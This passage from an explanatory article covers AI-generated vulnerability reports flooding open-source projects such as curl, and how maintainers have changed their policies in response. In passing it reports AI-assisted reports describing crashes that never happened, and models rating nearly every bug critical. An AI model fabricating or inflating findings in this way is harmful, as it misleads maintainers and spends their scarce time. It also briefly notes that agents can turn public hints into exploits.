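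Another delay follows the patch. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, summarises a paper for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. According to the paper, an application may contain many open-source components, and each needs its own patch and release, in sequence. A bug that Anthropic counts as patched can therefore remain in products that people use.

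### How projects have changed their rules

Curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports on 1 February 2026 and left HackerOne. Invented reports largely disappeared, and better ones soon replaced them. Ending the payments removed one reason to submit careless work, but AI models also improved during the same months, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the new policy. In June, curl announced that it would stop accepting vulnerability reports for a month.

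Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that several bug bounty programmes have shut down or banned AI-written reports. Stenberg says that almost all the good reports curl receives now involve AI, so a ban there would exclude most of them.

A project could instead require every report to include a working PoC. That would have stopped the fabricated HTTP/3 report, because the crash it described did not happen. It would have done little about the November batch, which came with files for reproducing the problems but mostly described ordinary bugs. A strict rule would also exclude real flaws that are hard to reproduce or never crash the program.

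Requiring a patch would move some of the work back to the finder. Stenberg notes in his slides that reports rarely contain fixes, although AI tools can now write patches and tests. Maintainers would still have to review each patch, which can be harder than confirming the bug.

Projects can also tell AI systems what they consider a vulnerability. Trail of Bits found that models rate almost everything critical without such guidance. It also found that the security documentation of PyCA, which maintains Python cryptography software, greatly reduced false positives. The company recommends adding an AGENTS.md file listing the project documents that AI agents should read. This helps only if the finder's system reads and follows the file.

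Valsorda argues that open-source maintainers no longer owe vulnerability reports special treatment. Maintainers normally treat a bug report or suggested change as a gift they are free to ignore. They made an exception for vulnerability reports because the reporter offered rare insight and kept it secret until users were safe. In his view, AI has removed both reasons. Maintainers and attackers can run the same models, so an outsider's finding is no longer rare, and keeping it secret does less to stop attackers from discovering it. He recommends that maintainers put their time into triage, quick fixes and prevention, including AI checks of their own code.

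The number of duplicates supports part of this argument. Garrity counted 1,654 in Anthropic's ledger, and Stenberg also sees several people reporting the same bug after running the same tools. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's related argument that AI agents can turn public hints about a flaw into a working exploit. Keeping a flaw secret therefore protects users for less time than it used to, and projects need to release fixes faster.

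But Valsorda goes too far when he says that a stranger's report is about as useful as a model's raw output. If the report includes a crashing input, the maintainer can confirm the crash in minutes without trusting the stranger, whereas raw output without one takes much longer to check. His argument is stronger for reports like many of those at curl, where the dispute is about whether a real bug matters. He also acknowledges that not everyone can run the best models yet, though he expected openly available models to catch up within three months.

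Ignoring outside reports is also risky, because some describe serious flaws, such as the HTTP/2 bug that Luna Tong reported to curl in September. Tong submitted the report through a service that curl had chosen to join, which fits Valsorda's exception for researchers a project already trusts.

The OSS Scanner service lets maintainers choose whether to receive reports that no person has reviewed. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends it for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, has started scanning its own code. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* credits a donation from Anthropic and cites the growing number of AI-generated reports as one reason for the work.

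Zorz describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, which asked about code contributions, not vulnerability reports. About a third of projects formally allow AI-assisted contributions, one in ten bans them, and the rest have no written policy or are still working on one. Existing policies mostly require contributors to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for checking the result.

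Three quarters of the maintainers use AI tools to help check submissions, but about a quarter have no check specifically for AI-assisted code. On projects with more than 50 contributors, maintainers estimated that nearly a third of proposed changes were "low quality or AI-generated". That category includes AI-generated code that may be good, so the estimate is a poor measure of quality. The same maintainers named burnout as their main concern, and on many projects they also have to fix the vulnerabilities.
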